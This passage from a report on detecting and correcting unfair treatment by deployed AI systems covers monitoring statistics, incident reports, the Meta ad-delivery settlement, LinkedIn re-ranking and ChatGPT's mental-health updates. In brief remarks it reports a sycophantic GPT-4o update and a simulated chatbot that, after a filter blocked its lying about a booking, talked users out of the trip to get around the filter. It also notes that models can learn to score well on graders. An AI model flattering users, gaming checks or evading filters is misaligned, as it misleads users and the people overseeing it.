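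| | Old version | New version | How often chance alone would produce a gap this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed, all users | 1,000 | 1,020 | About two times in three |
| People harmed, vulnerable group | 20 | 40 | About one time in a hundred |

The doubled risk is clear only in a separate analysis of that group. With a tenth as many users, the counts for the group would be 2 and 4, too few to prove anything. Companies often don't know which users are vulnerable, so they may be unable to make the comparison.

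A/B tests also miss whatever the company does not measure. OpenAI's test of a GPT-4o update showed that users liked it, but the test did not measure sycophancy. Short tests miss slow harms, because a two-week test ends before a borrower defaults or a user becomes dependent on a chatbot. A company can reduce this problem by keeping a random group of users on the old version for several months. An A/B test will also not reveal a feedback loop if the company later trains one model on data from both groups of users.

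### Pilots

A pilot puts the whole system into real use for a limited period, with real consequences. It can show whether staff follow the output, how much extra work the system causes and whether the people affected can get a mistake corrected.

Pilots are often too small to show whether a model is fair. If Amsterdam's model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the city would have needed about 6,400 applicants, four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Comparing smaller groups would require an even longer pilot.

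Without a comparison group, it is also hard to tell whether a change came from the model or from different applicants. Randomly assigning cases to the old and new processes solves this. Choosing what to measure is just as important. In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) recommend that trials of medical AI prioritise patients' outcomes, health equity and the effect on staff's work over narrow measures of performance. A randomised pilot can still end before slow harms appear, and it cannot show what happens once everyone knows how the system works and adapts to it.

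### Deciding not to release

Some objections, such as the Amsterdam council's objection to scoring every applicant, do not depend on how well a system performs. A team may also find that it has no acceptable target, or that it could detect a serious harm only after many people had suffered it. In these cases, the team can avoid the harm by not building the system, and deciding early saves the most money. Rismani and colleagues note that harms from machine learning are often discovered only after they have happened, when they are much harder and more expensive to correct.

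The usual reply is that the existing process may be worse, and the evidence that Tipton and colleagues reviewed gives this some support. In 2005 the United States began ranking lung transplant candidates by a new score instead of mainly by waiting time. Under the old system, 43.8% of Black patients and 30.8% of white patients died or became too ill for a transplant within three years of joining the list. Under the new one, the figures were 14.0% and 13.3%. Rejecting the score because it was an algorithm would have kept a much more unequal system in place.

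The review found only three studies that compared an algorithm with what came before it, and none concluded that disparities had worsened. One was the lung study. Another found a smaller racial gap in access to the kidney transplant waiting list, and the third concluded that a tool for emergency patients with suspected heart problems had no effect on disparities. Eleven other studies found that algorithms perpetuated or worsened disparities, but these studies examined an algorithm alone or compared it with another algorithm. They show that the algorithms could be fairer, not that patients would be better off without them.

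Three studies are too few to support a general rule, and the reviewers rated two of them as having a high risk of bias. The studies also compared one period with another, so other changes in medicine may have contributed to the results. An organisation with a biased human process also has options other than releasing an AI system. A welfare office that finds its caseworkers are unfair could give them clearer criteria or investigate fewer people. A fair comparison would include those options and would require measurements of the old process from before the change. The lung study could compare the two systems because its data included patients who had joined the list in the five years before the new score.

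## Detecting harm after release: monitoring, incident reports and audits

After a bank releases a loan model, it can learn about unfair treatment from its own records, complaints, or outsiders who test the system. The records cover every applicant but contain only what the bank chose to measure. A complaint can reveal a harm that nobody thought to measure, but not how common it is.

### The steps of monitoring

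The bank first chooses what to compare between groups. Repayment matters most but takes years to observe, so the bank might also track the share of each group that the model flags and the share of flagged applicants that staff refuse. A sudden rise in flags gives an early warning, although it doesn't show whether the flags are wrong. The bank then records or estimates each applicant's group, waits for outcomes, calculates the measure for each group and checks whether the gap exceeds a limit it set in advance.

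Suppose a bank checks ten groups every month and raises an alarm whenever a difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. That makes 120 checks a year, and about six would raise false alarms even if the model treated everyone alike. Staff who have investigated six false alarms may ignore a real one. A stricter test reduces false alarms but needs more data to detect a real gap. The bank should decide how large a gap has to be before it matters, because with enough applicants even a trivial difference becomes significant.

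There is no agreed procedure for detecting harm after release. In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report based on three workshops and 87 papers. Practitioners said they lacked trusted standards and often did not know what to monitor. Rao, Keller and colleagues list such problems and leave the solutions to later work.

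### How many people a comparison needs

The number of people required in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' false positive rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. Detecting a gap between rates of 10% and 12% takes about 3,800 people per group, while a gap between 10% and 14% takes about 1,000. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

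All of these must be people who should not be flagged. Half of group A defaults at the bank, so finding 3,800 creditworthy applicants takes about 7,700 applicants from that group. Group B, with a 20% default rate, needs about 4,800.

A small group might have 500 applicants a year, of whom 400 are creditworthy. If the bank has enough other applicants to know their false positive rate almost exactly, it needs fewer people from the small group. But to tell a rate of 12% in the small group from 10% among the others, it still needs about 2,100 creditworthy applicants, which would take more than five years to collect. With one year's data, the bank has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the small group's rate is 15% or more.

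A result of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence of fairness for a small group. If the model wrongly flags 48 of the 400, the measured rate is 12%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 15%. To narrow this range, the bank could combine its data with those of other banks that use the same model. It could also combine several years of its own data, though the model or the applicants may have changed over that time. Someone at the bank could also read the 48 files. If many of those applicants have seasonal incomes, the bank has found a likely cause years before a statistical test would have confirmed the gap.

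### When nobody has recorded the group

Many organisations don't ask for customers' race, and some customers decline to give it. Analysts in the United States often estimate it from surnames and addresses, using census data. With only two groups, the calculation is

odds that a person is Black = odds from the surname × (share of all Black residents who live in the area / share of all white residents who live there)

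Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. If a neighbourhood is home to 0.04% of a state's Black residents and 0.01% of its white residents, someone with that surname who lives there is four times as likely to be Black as white, so the probability that they are Black is 80%. This calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group.

Errors in these estimates usually make the gap between groups look smaller. If the true false positive rates are 10% and 14%, and a random fifth of each estimated group really belongs to the other, the bank will measure 10.8% and 13.2%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, and the number of people needed in each group to detect it rises from about 1,000 to about 2,900. Errors that aren't random can also exaggerate a gap. If the method mostly misclassifies Black people who live in rich, mainly white neighbourhoods,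 the people it still counts as Black will be poorer on average than Black applicants in general.

Outside auditors have even less data. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who saw an advertisement, but it reports their region. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, used voter records that include race to build an audience of white people from some regions and Black people from others. Meta's regional counts then showed how many people of each race had seen an advertisement. This method works only for advertisements that the auditors place themselves.

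### Outcomes that are missing or that the system has changed

Rao and colleagues cite findings that true outcomes after release are often late, expensive or unavailable. The bank has all three problems. Because of selective labels, it cannot calculate a false positive rate from its ordinary records. To learn how many flagged applicants would repay, it could approve a small random share of them and accept the extra defaults.

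Self-negating predictions are harder to deal with. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients in each of two groups as likely to get pneumonia, and 50 in each group would get it without extra care. Staff act on the warnings for group A and prevent half of the 50 expected cases, but ignore the warnings for group B. The records then show 25 cases in group A and 50 in group B, for false discovery rates of 75% and 50%. The model looks less reliable for group A, which benefited more from its warnings, than for group B, where staff ignored them.

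To avoid this mistake, the hospital must record what staff did after each warning. Even then the comparison is difficult, because staff probably give the most care to the sickest patients. Withholding the score in randomly chosen cases, as the Dane County bail trial did, makes the comparison more reliable, but a hospital could hardly justify withholding a warning it knows is useful.

### Fairness drift in medicine

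Models can become less accurate as patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, a model for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, produced 43% more alerts than before and had to be taken out of service temporarily. Fairness drift, a change over time in how much a model's performance differs between groups, can happen even if nobody modifies the model.

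In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) measured algorithmic bias over ten years. They trained models on 2013 records of operations on US military veterans to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then tested them on nearly 1.6 million operations from 2014 to 2023. They left one copy of each model unchanged. For the other copy, software tracked calibration (how closely predicted risks match actual ones) across all patients and adjusted the model when calibration worsened. The software adjusted the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

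Updating improved the models overall more reliably than it reduced the gaps between groups.

| Gap between groups | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission: accuracy for women and men | Grew | Returned to near its original size |
| Mortality: accuracy for women and men | Grew | Grew less |
| Pneumonia: accuracy for women and men | Grew | Grew about as much |
| Pneumonia: accuracy for Black and white patients | Grew | Still grew, though accuracy improved for both groups |
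| Pneumonia: calibration for women and men | Shrank | Stayed about the same |

Without updates, the gap in the last row shrank because the model's risk estimates got worse for men and stayed about as good for women. The updates repaired the estimates for men, which preserved the original gap. Men accounted for 91% of the operations, and an update fitted to all patients is fitted mostly to men. A hospital that tracked only the gap would have concluded that the updates made the model less fair, so it needs to track each group's results as well.

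The choice of measure also affects the conclusion. In 2013 all three models were more accurate for women than for men. But among patients who were later readmitted, the readmission model's detection rate was 14 percentage points lower for women than for men, and for pneumonia the gap was 18 points. Most patients have no complications, so overall accuracy mainly reflects how well a model recognises those patients.

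Even this dataset was too small for some groups. It included 11,396 operations on Native American and Alaska Native patients in the ten years of testing, or about 290 a quarter. At the average rate, about seven of those would lead to pneumonia. Davis and colleagues therefore limited their comparisons to Black and white patients, and to women and men. They call the study exploratory. They used a stricter significance threshold than usual, but they tested many trends and did not correct for the number of tests. Doctors did not use these models, so the study shows how predictions drift but not whether patients came to harm.

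In 2022 *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* asked how hospitals should test for fairness drift, how to update a model fairly, and when to pause one. The veterans' data show that updating a model for the whole population can't be relied on to restore fairness, which partly answers the second question.

### Testing chatbots with names and dialects

A chatbot company can compare how it treats different groups, without waiting for outcomes, by sending the same request on behalf of different users. OpenAI did this by changing the user's name, and *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reported no difference in overall quality between groups. Where the name changed the reply, less than 1% of the differences reflected a harmful stereotype.

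Names may be a poor way to look for unequal treatment, however. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four ways a chatbot might learn a user's race: a first name, an explicit label, earlier conversations, and a question written in African American English. They gave GPT-5.2 and two small open models 14.8 million prompts about medical care, salaries and legal rights. The right answer never depended on race. For example, one prompt asked whether someone with unexplained weight loss should see a doctor.

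The researchers measured how each cue changed the answers, then correlated these changes between cues. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues had the same pattern of effects. The average correlation was 0.98 between Black and white users with the same type of cue, but 0.66 between different types of cue for the same group. The type of cue therefore affected the answers more than the race it signalled. Average answers for Black and white users hardly differed when the cue was a name, but often differed when it was dialect or an explicit label. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 gave Black users more favourable answers with some cues and less favourable ones with others.

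OpenAI's study is therefore good evidence that a name alone rarely triggers a stereotype, but not much evidence about people whose way of writing reveals their background. Tonneau and colleagues' results also have limits. The models could answer only with yes, no or a number, which is unlike most conversations. Not all Black Americans use the dialect, and a model may be reacting to the grammar rather than race. That distinction matters for finding the cause, but it doesn't change the answer the user gets.

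Stating a group outright gives different results, possibly because safety measures react more strongly to an explicit mention of identity than to dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) offers this explanation, which is consistent with its findings. If this is right, tests that name the group may trigger protections that most users never receive because they don't state their group.

The company must also choose what to compare. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), two models each refused requests at the same rate whatever the user's identity, but their tone differed between groups on measures such as politeness and hedging. Counting refusals would not have revealed this. But a difference in tone isn't always harmful, since a more cautious answer to a medical question may be the better one.

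### Analysing real conversations

Companies also analyse real conversations, because tests with invented users can't show what people actually ask. Anthropic's Clio tool does this for Claude and gives researchers summaries of common patterns instead of individual conversations. Rao and colleagues list several limits that Clio's developers acknowledge. More detailed summaries weaken privacy, the tool cannot establish what a user intended, and patterns in one company's chatbot may not hold for another's.

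Privacy protection is probably the most serious limit on monitoring for fairness, because summaries broad enough to protect individuals can also hide a small group. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot gave harmful advice to only 2% of users, and a summary of typical conversations could easily leave them out. Analyzing conversations also doesn't show what happened to users afterwards.

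### Why counts of incident reports are not rates

Incident reports come from people who experienced or noticed harm, so the number of reports depends on both how much harm occurs and how often people report it. If one group suffers twice as much harm as average but is half as likely to report it, its share of the reports will look normal.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, work out what one can still infer. They compare a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who used the system. Suppose a group makes up 20% of a bank's applicants and 35% of its complaints, so it is over-represented by a factor of 1.75. If the group files at most 1.25 times as many reports per case of harm as the average applicant does, then

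relative risk of harm ≥ 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4

The group therefore suffers harm at least 40% more often than average. If it might file twice as many reports per case as average, the lower limit falls to 0.875 times the average rate, and the bank can't conclude from the complaints that the group is harmed more often. The bank can't work out this reporting factor from complaints alone. It would have to survey applicants or check a random sample of decisions.

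Dai and colleagues also show how to raise an alarm while reports are still arriving. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every report would eventually produce a false alarm, so one of their methods treats the evidence as a series of bets. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users, and the analyst wants an alarm if it files more than 20% of the reports. The analyst starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.8 for each report from the group and by 0.8 for every other report. If the group files exactly 20% of the reports, the score does not grow on average, because 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. If the group files half of the reports, the score typically grows by 44% with every two reports.

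The alarm goes off when the score passes the number of groups divided by the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm. With 29 groups and a 10% chance, the threshold is 290. A group filing half the reports would reach it after about 31 reports. The full method also adjusts the size of the bets as it goes.

The researchers tried this on 2021 reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. They took the reports from a US government database and processed them in the order they arrived. The betting method flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk. But the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. They also had a database that includes mandatory reports from doctors and manufacturers, and few AI systems have anything comparable.

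People can report harm only if they know it happened. A customer can see that a chatbot insulted them, but a rejected loan applicant can't see that the bank approved similar people from another group. Unequal treatment often becomes visible only when someone combines many reports, and *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) found that many reporting systems are not designed to do that. These systems seem to have had little effect beyond collecting reports. Participants in NIST's workshops said that public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on news coverage, which is a further source of bias.

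### Acting on an alarm

Monitoring reduces harm only if someone acts on what it finds. Amsterdam knew its caseworkers were biased but went back to relying on them when its model failed. OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users despite its testers' misgivings.

Participants in the NIST workshops said it was often unclear what an organisation planned to do when monitoring detected a problem. They also pointed to the cost of monitoring, the shortage of qualified staff and the lack of incentives to report incidents. An organisation can address the first of these problems before release by naming who must respond to an alarm, setting a deadline, and choosing a default action such as raising the threshold or pausing the system. Otherwise the staff who find a problem have to argue for a pause once the system is in use and stopping it is expensive.

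### Whether companies improve after a public audit

Outsiders can add pressure by publishing what they find. The best-known example is Gender Shades, an audit of commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. In May 2017, Gender Shades tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, on photographs of members of parliament, chosen so that darker-skinned women were well represented. The researchers sent the companies the results in December and named them publicly in February 2018.

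*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. The table shows the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates among the groups tested.

| Product | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 points |
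| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 points |

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall error rates fell too, so the companies did not narrow the gap by making the software worse for others. The audit probably contributed to these changes, since IBM and Microsoft referred to it when they announced their updates. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, because nobody knows how their products would have scored in 2017.

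The companies might also have improved more on this kind of test than in general, although Raji and Buolamwini had not given them the photographs. Measured error rates also depend heavily on the method. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a similar test, but counted only results in which the software was at least 99% confident, while the auditors counted every result and measured 17%. Better gender classification does not guarantee fairness in other uses of face recognition. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms, including many that check whether two photographs show the same person, and often found false match rates 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

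IBM caused a different harm when it tried to fix the lack of diversity in its training data. It compiled a collection of faces from photographs on the website Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

Companies may also fix only the product or use that an audit exposed. After audits and a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers advertisements for housing, and later for jobs and credit. Imana and colleagues then tested advertisements for education, which the change did not cover. They paired advertisements for for-profit colleges, where a larger share of students are Black, with advertisements for public universities that were also easy to enter and offered online courses. Both advertisements targeted the same audience, so differences in who was online should have affected them equally.

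Meta showed the for-profit colleges' advertisements to a larger share of Black users, and the difference was statistically significant in two of the three pairs. The difference grew when the researchers replaced neutral pictures with the kind the colleges actually use. The researchers also advertised three colleges that had faced legal scrutiny over their recruitment or marketing, and found the same pattern. They had requested an audience that was half Black and half white, so a college that targets its advertisements fairly can still reach the two groups unequally.

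## Correcting a running system: ad delivery, candidate rankings and chatbot replies

In June 2022 the US Justice Department accused Meta of discriminating in how it showed housing advertisements, and filed a settlement along with the complaint. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum according to the department. It also agreed to build a correction into its live advertising system. This correction is unusually easy to examine because the targets, the reviewer's reports and an outside evaluation are all public.

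### Why a balanced audience can get an unbalanced ad

Whenever a space for an ad opens in somebody's feed, Meta runs an auction among the ads aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Suppose a landlord bids $10 per click and targets men and women alike, and Meta predicts that 2% of women and 1.5% of men will click. Leaving ad quality aside, the ad is worth 20 cents in an auction to reach a woman and 15 cents in one to reach a man. If the best competing ad is always worth 18 cents, the landlord reaches only women. Competing ads vary in practice, so the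 split would be less extreme, but a small difference in predicted interest can still become a large difference in who sees the ad. Competition alone can also skew who sees an ad, as with the shop that outbids an employer for parents' attention.

The complaint against Meta alleged that its predictions used information related to sex and race (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, 2023).

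### How the Variance Reduction System adjusts bids

Meta's correction, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), compares the people who could have seen an ad with the people who did. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) defines the eligible audience as everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. Each person counts toward the baseline in proportion to the number of ads they saw. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women, but the women saw 60 ads each and the men 40, the baseline is 60% women.

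In their 2023 paper on VRS, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues at Meta argue that the eligible audience is a reasonable baseline because it doesn't depend on the ranking algorithm, and because Meta already restricts how housing advertisers can target. But a landlord who advertises only around a mostly white town has a mostly white eligible audience, and VRS will preserve that.

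While an ad runs, the system repeatedly counts its impressions (the times it appeared on a screen) by group, adding random noise to the counts to protect privacy. Gender comes from users' profiles, and Meta estimates race from names and postcodes. In each auction, a controller then either raises the advertiser's bid or leaves it unchanged, though one variant can lower the bid instead. In the landlord's case, raising the bid by 30% in auctions for men would lift the ad's value from 15 cents to 19.5 cents, enough to beat the competing ad.

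The controller receives a numerical summary of the user's data and, for each group, only whether the ad has so far reached too few or too many of its members. It never receives the user's own race or gender. Meta trained it by reinforcement learning on past auctions, with a reward that rises with each impression for an under-served group and falls with each one for an over-served group. If men are under-served and the next 50 impressions go to 30 men and 20 women, the reward is 10. In effect, the controller has to learn which kinds of user it should show the ad to because doing so tends to close the gap.

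The correction is delayed because the system must count some impressions before it can react. In Imana and colleagues' tests, the correction took a few hours to have an effect.

### Variance and coverage

The settlement has its own meaning of variance, which differs from the usual statistical one:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |share of eligible impressions − share of delivered impressions|

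If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and 60% of an ad's impressions go to women, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10%. That is the share of impressions that would have to move from one group to the other to match the eligible audience. For race, the formula uses four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else.

An ad can stay within a 10% limit on variance even if it reaches nobody in a small group. If Black users make up 8% of the eligible audience and none of them see the ad, the variance is 8% as long as no other group's share falls.

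Coverage is the share of housing ads whose variance stays within a limit over a four-month period. A letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set coverage targets that rose in three stages during 2023. The consultancy Guidehouse checked the results. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), published in March, covers the first period under the final targets, and its October report of the same name covers May to August 2024. The table gives the figures for ads with at least 300 impressions.

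| Variance limit | Target, April 2023 | Final target | Result, Sept–Dec 2023 | Result, May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 69.7% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 48.5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target, although only narrowly for race at first. About one housing ad in six still had a racial variance above 10% in mid-2024. The figures also don't show how much of the coverage is due to VRS, since some ads would have been within the limits without it.

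Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied. Meta had proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid its fees, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse tested the calculation on artificial data and found that the results depended on how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone a race. It also learned that a fault in late 2023 had made many of Meta's samples of eligible users smaller than intended, but concluded that the shortfall was too small to change the outcome. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no information about what the correction cost advertisers.

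### What outsiders found

Imana and colleagues ran the same ad twice, with and without VRS. They used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, and labelled one copy of each as housing to switch VRS on. They could not use real housing ads because advertisers must label those as housing, which would leave no copy without VRS. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records and contained equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Six ads, two characteristics and three audiences made 36 pairs.

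Without VRS, racial variance was above 10% in all 18 tests. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Gender variance needed less correction, since it was below 5% in 15 of 18 tests even without VRS.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average delivery of the ads that VRS had corrected. That is partly circular, because ads will tend to lie close to their own average. But their estimate of 42% Black users was close to the 43% they calculated from the number of people on their lists whom Meta could match to an account, so the reduction in racial variance is probably real. The housing label might also affect delivery in ways other than through VRS, and this design cannot separate those effects from the effect of VRS.

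With VRS on, the same budget reached 9.82% fewer people on average, so a landlord who would have reached 10,000 people would reach about 9,000. The cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%.

Meta also applies VRS to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not require, but it seemed to do much less there. The hair-product ad went to Black users 60–65% of the time without VRS, 43–44% under the housing label, and 55–60% under the job or credit label. These figures come from one ad tested on three audiences, so they suggest that the voluntary version is weaker but don't reliably measure how much weaker.

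The settlement's definitions leave other gaps:

- Variance counts impressions, not people. If the baseline is equal, an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero.
- Coverage gives every ad the same weight, whatever its size. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% received 79% of all impressions. If housing ads are similar, Meta could leave its biggest campaigns uncorrected and still meet the 81% target for race among ads with more than 1,000 impressions. There is no evidence that it did so.
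- The system checks race and gender separately. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, objects that it ignores combinations of the two, as well as disability and national origin.

### Levelling down and who pays

Levelling down means making groups equal by giving the better-served group less, without giving the other group more. Suppose an ad's eligible audience has equal numbers of men and women, and no one sees the ad more than once. A $20 budget reaches 600 men and 400 women. The next table shows three ways to remove the gap.

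| | Men reached | Women reached | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 600 | 400 | 10% |
| Levelling down | 380 | 380 | 0% |
| Redistribution | 500 | 500 | 0% |
| Levelling up | 600 | 600 | 0% |

All three corrections satisfy the settlement equally well, but under the first, 20 fewer women learn about the home, even though the correction was meant to help women.

In four of the six outside tests with the hair-product ad, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups. Black users and women normally see more of that ad, so the under-served groups were white users and men. Nobody has published a similar test with a housing ad that under-serves Black users, but the settlement does not rule out the same result.

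Levelling up costs more. At two cents a person, reaching 600 men and 600 women costs $24 instead of $20, and more if the additional women are expensive to reach. Under VRS, the advertiser pays more per person, so a fixed budget reaches fewer people. Meta could bear part of the cost instead, for example by using the raised bid to decide who wins the auction but charging the advertiser as if it had not raised the bid. Imana and colleagues also suggest requiring that the correction never reduce an ad's total impressions.

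They also tried splitting each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most of 36 comparisons with VRS, this reached more people in every group for the same money. Equal spending doesn't guarantee equal impressions, but the result suggests that much of VRS's cost comes from its design rather than from fairness itself. Housing advertisers can't split their budgets this way because Meta bars them from targeting by gender. Meta would have to do it for them, using each person's gender and estimated race directly, which VRS was designed to avoid.

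### When court oversight was due to end

Meta's obligations under the settlement were due to end with its term on 27 June 2026. The government had promised not to sue Meta over the same allegations during the term. As of November 2025, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* had no entries after January 2023, and so no sign of an extension or early end. It is unclear whether Meta kept VRS running after the term, or at what coverage.

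Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a guide for developers updated a month before that date, still barred housing, job and financial advertisers from selecting people by gender or postcode. It did not mention VRS. Those restrictions limit whom an advertiser can select, but the lawsuit was also about how Meta's algorithm then chose who saw the ads.

Federal pressure had weakened by then. In April 2024 the housing department, HUD, issued guidance on how the Fair Housing Act applies to digital advertising. HUD withdrew it effective September 2025, the law firm Orrick (2026) reports. In January 2026 HUD also proposed eliminating its regulations on policies that disproportionately harm a protected group (Rusovki and Silver, 2026, *Next Steps For Fair Housing Enforcement As HUD Backs Out*).

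### LinkedIn's re-ranking of candidates

Recruiters search LinkedIn's database for candidates and get a list ordered by predicted suitability. Because they look mostly at the top, a small difference in average scores between groups can push most members of one group out of sight. Unlike ad delivery, this ranking involves no bids that LinkedIn could adjust. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems with Application to LinkedIn Talent Search* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how the company instead re-ordered the lists, taking gender into account.

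The method calculates each gender's share of all members who match the recruiter's search and uses it as the target. It then fills the list from the top. If a group's target share is p, the first k places should contain at least p × k of its members, rounded down, and at most p × k, rounded up. When a group is about to fall below its minimum, its best remaining candidate gets the next place. Otherwise, the place goes to the best remaining candidate from any group still below its maximum.

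Suppose 40% of matching candidates are women. The best four men score 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92, and the best two women score 0.91 and 0.89. Ordinary ranking puts four men and one woman in the first five places. The corrected ranking works like this:

| Place | Minimum number of women so far | Candidate chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Man, 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | Man, 0.94 |
| 3 | 1 | Woman, 0.91 |
| 4 | 1 | Man, 0.93 |
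| 5 | 2 | Woman, 0.89 |

The man who scored 0.92 drops from fourth place to sixth. The order within each gender stays the same, and the loss in average score is small because the candidates' scores were close. The loss would be larger if one group's scores were much lower.

LinkedIn tested the re-ranking on real recruiters in an A/B test, and the share of searches with representative results nearly tripled, to about 95%. Business measures, such as how many messages recruiters sent and how many of those candidates accepted, did not change significantly. LinkedIn then introduced the re-ranking for all users of its recruiting product worldwide.

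The test is good evidence that the correction changed the lists with little harm to the company's business, but much weaker evidence that women benefited. The total number of messages could stay the same whether recruiters contacted more women or scrolled past them, and the study did not track whether candidates got interviews or job offers. The target also depends on who matches the search. If women are less likely to list a skill they have, both the pool and the corrected list will undercount them.

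*Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2021) tested whether fairer rankings change who gets hired. Participants chose workers in simulated hiring tasks based on data from the freelancing site TaskRabbit, and one of the rankings used LinkedIn's method. Fairer rankings generally raised the selection rate of the under-represented group, but the size of the benefit depended heavily on the kind of job and the candidates' profiles. The choices had no real consequences, so the results don't establish what LinkedIn's recruiters did, but they suggest that equal visibility can't be relied on to produce equal hiring, particularly where employers already prefer one gender for the work.

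### ChatGPT's replies in conversations about mental health

In October 2025, six months after the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to users in distress. Its report, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), covers conversations that show signs of psychosis or mania, involve suicide or self-harm, or suggest that the user is emotionally dependent on the chatbot. More than 170 mental health experts helped OpenAI write sample replies, define good and bad ones, and rate the results. The updated model was meant to avoid confirming delusions, direct people to professional help and encourage contact with other people.

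| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in undesired replies, real conversations | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall compared with GPT-4o, difficult cases rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable replies in automated tests, previous GPT-5 and update | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |

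Every measurement showed an improvement, but its size depended on the grader and the comparison. On the automated test for psychosis and mania, unacceptable replies fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of almost 90%. Clinicians found a reduction of 39%, though they compared the update with an older model and rated different conversations. They also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so some of the disagreement is about what a good reply is.

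The automated test is also weak because OpenAI used the same definitions of a good reply to improve the model and to grade it. A model could learn to score well without improving as much at helping people. Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbot did something similar when it learned to talk users out of the trip after a filter stopped it from lying about a booking.

A percentage reduction also leaves out the starting point. A 65% fall could be from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. At the reported rate, about 1,500 of every million weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so even a low failure rate can affect many people.

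Fewer bad replies may not mean a proportional reduction in harm. Suppose 100 replies are bad by OpenAI's definition and five of them contribute to somebody getting hurt. Removing 65 of the other 95 would achieve the reported reduction without preventing any injuries. If an update removed only the five harmful replies, it would prevent all the injuries but reduce bad replies by just 5%. OpenAI did not report what happened to users afterwards, so the real effect could be anywhere in between. Someone who receives a safer reply might call a helpline, but might also rephrase the question or turn to another chatbot.

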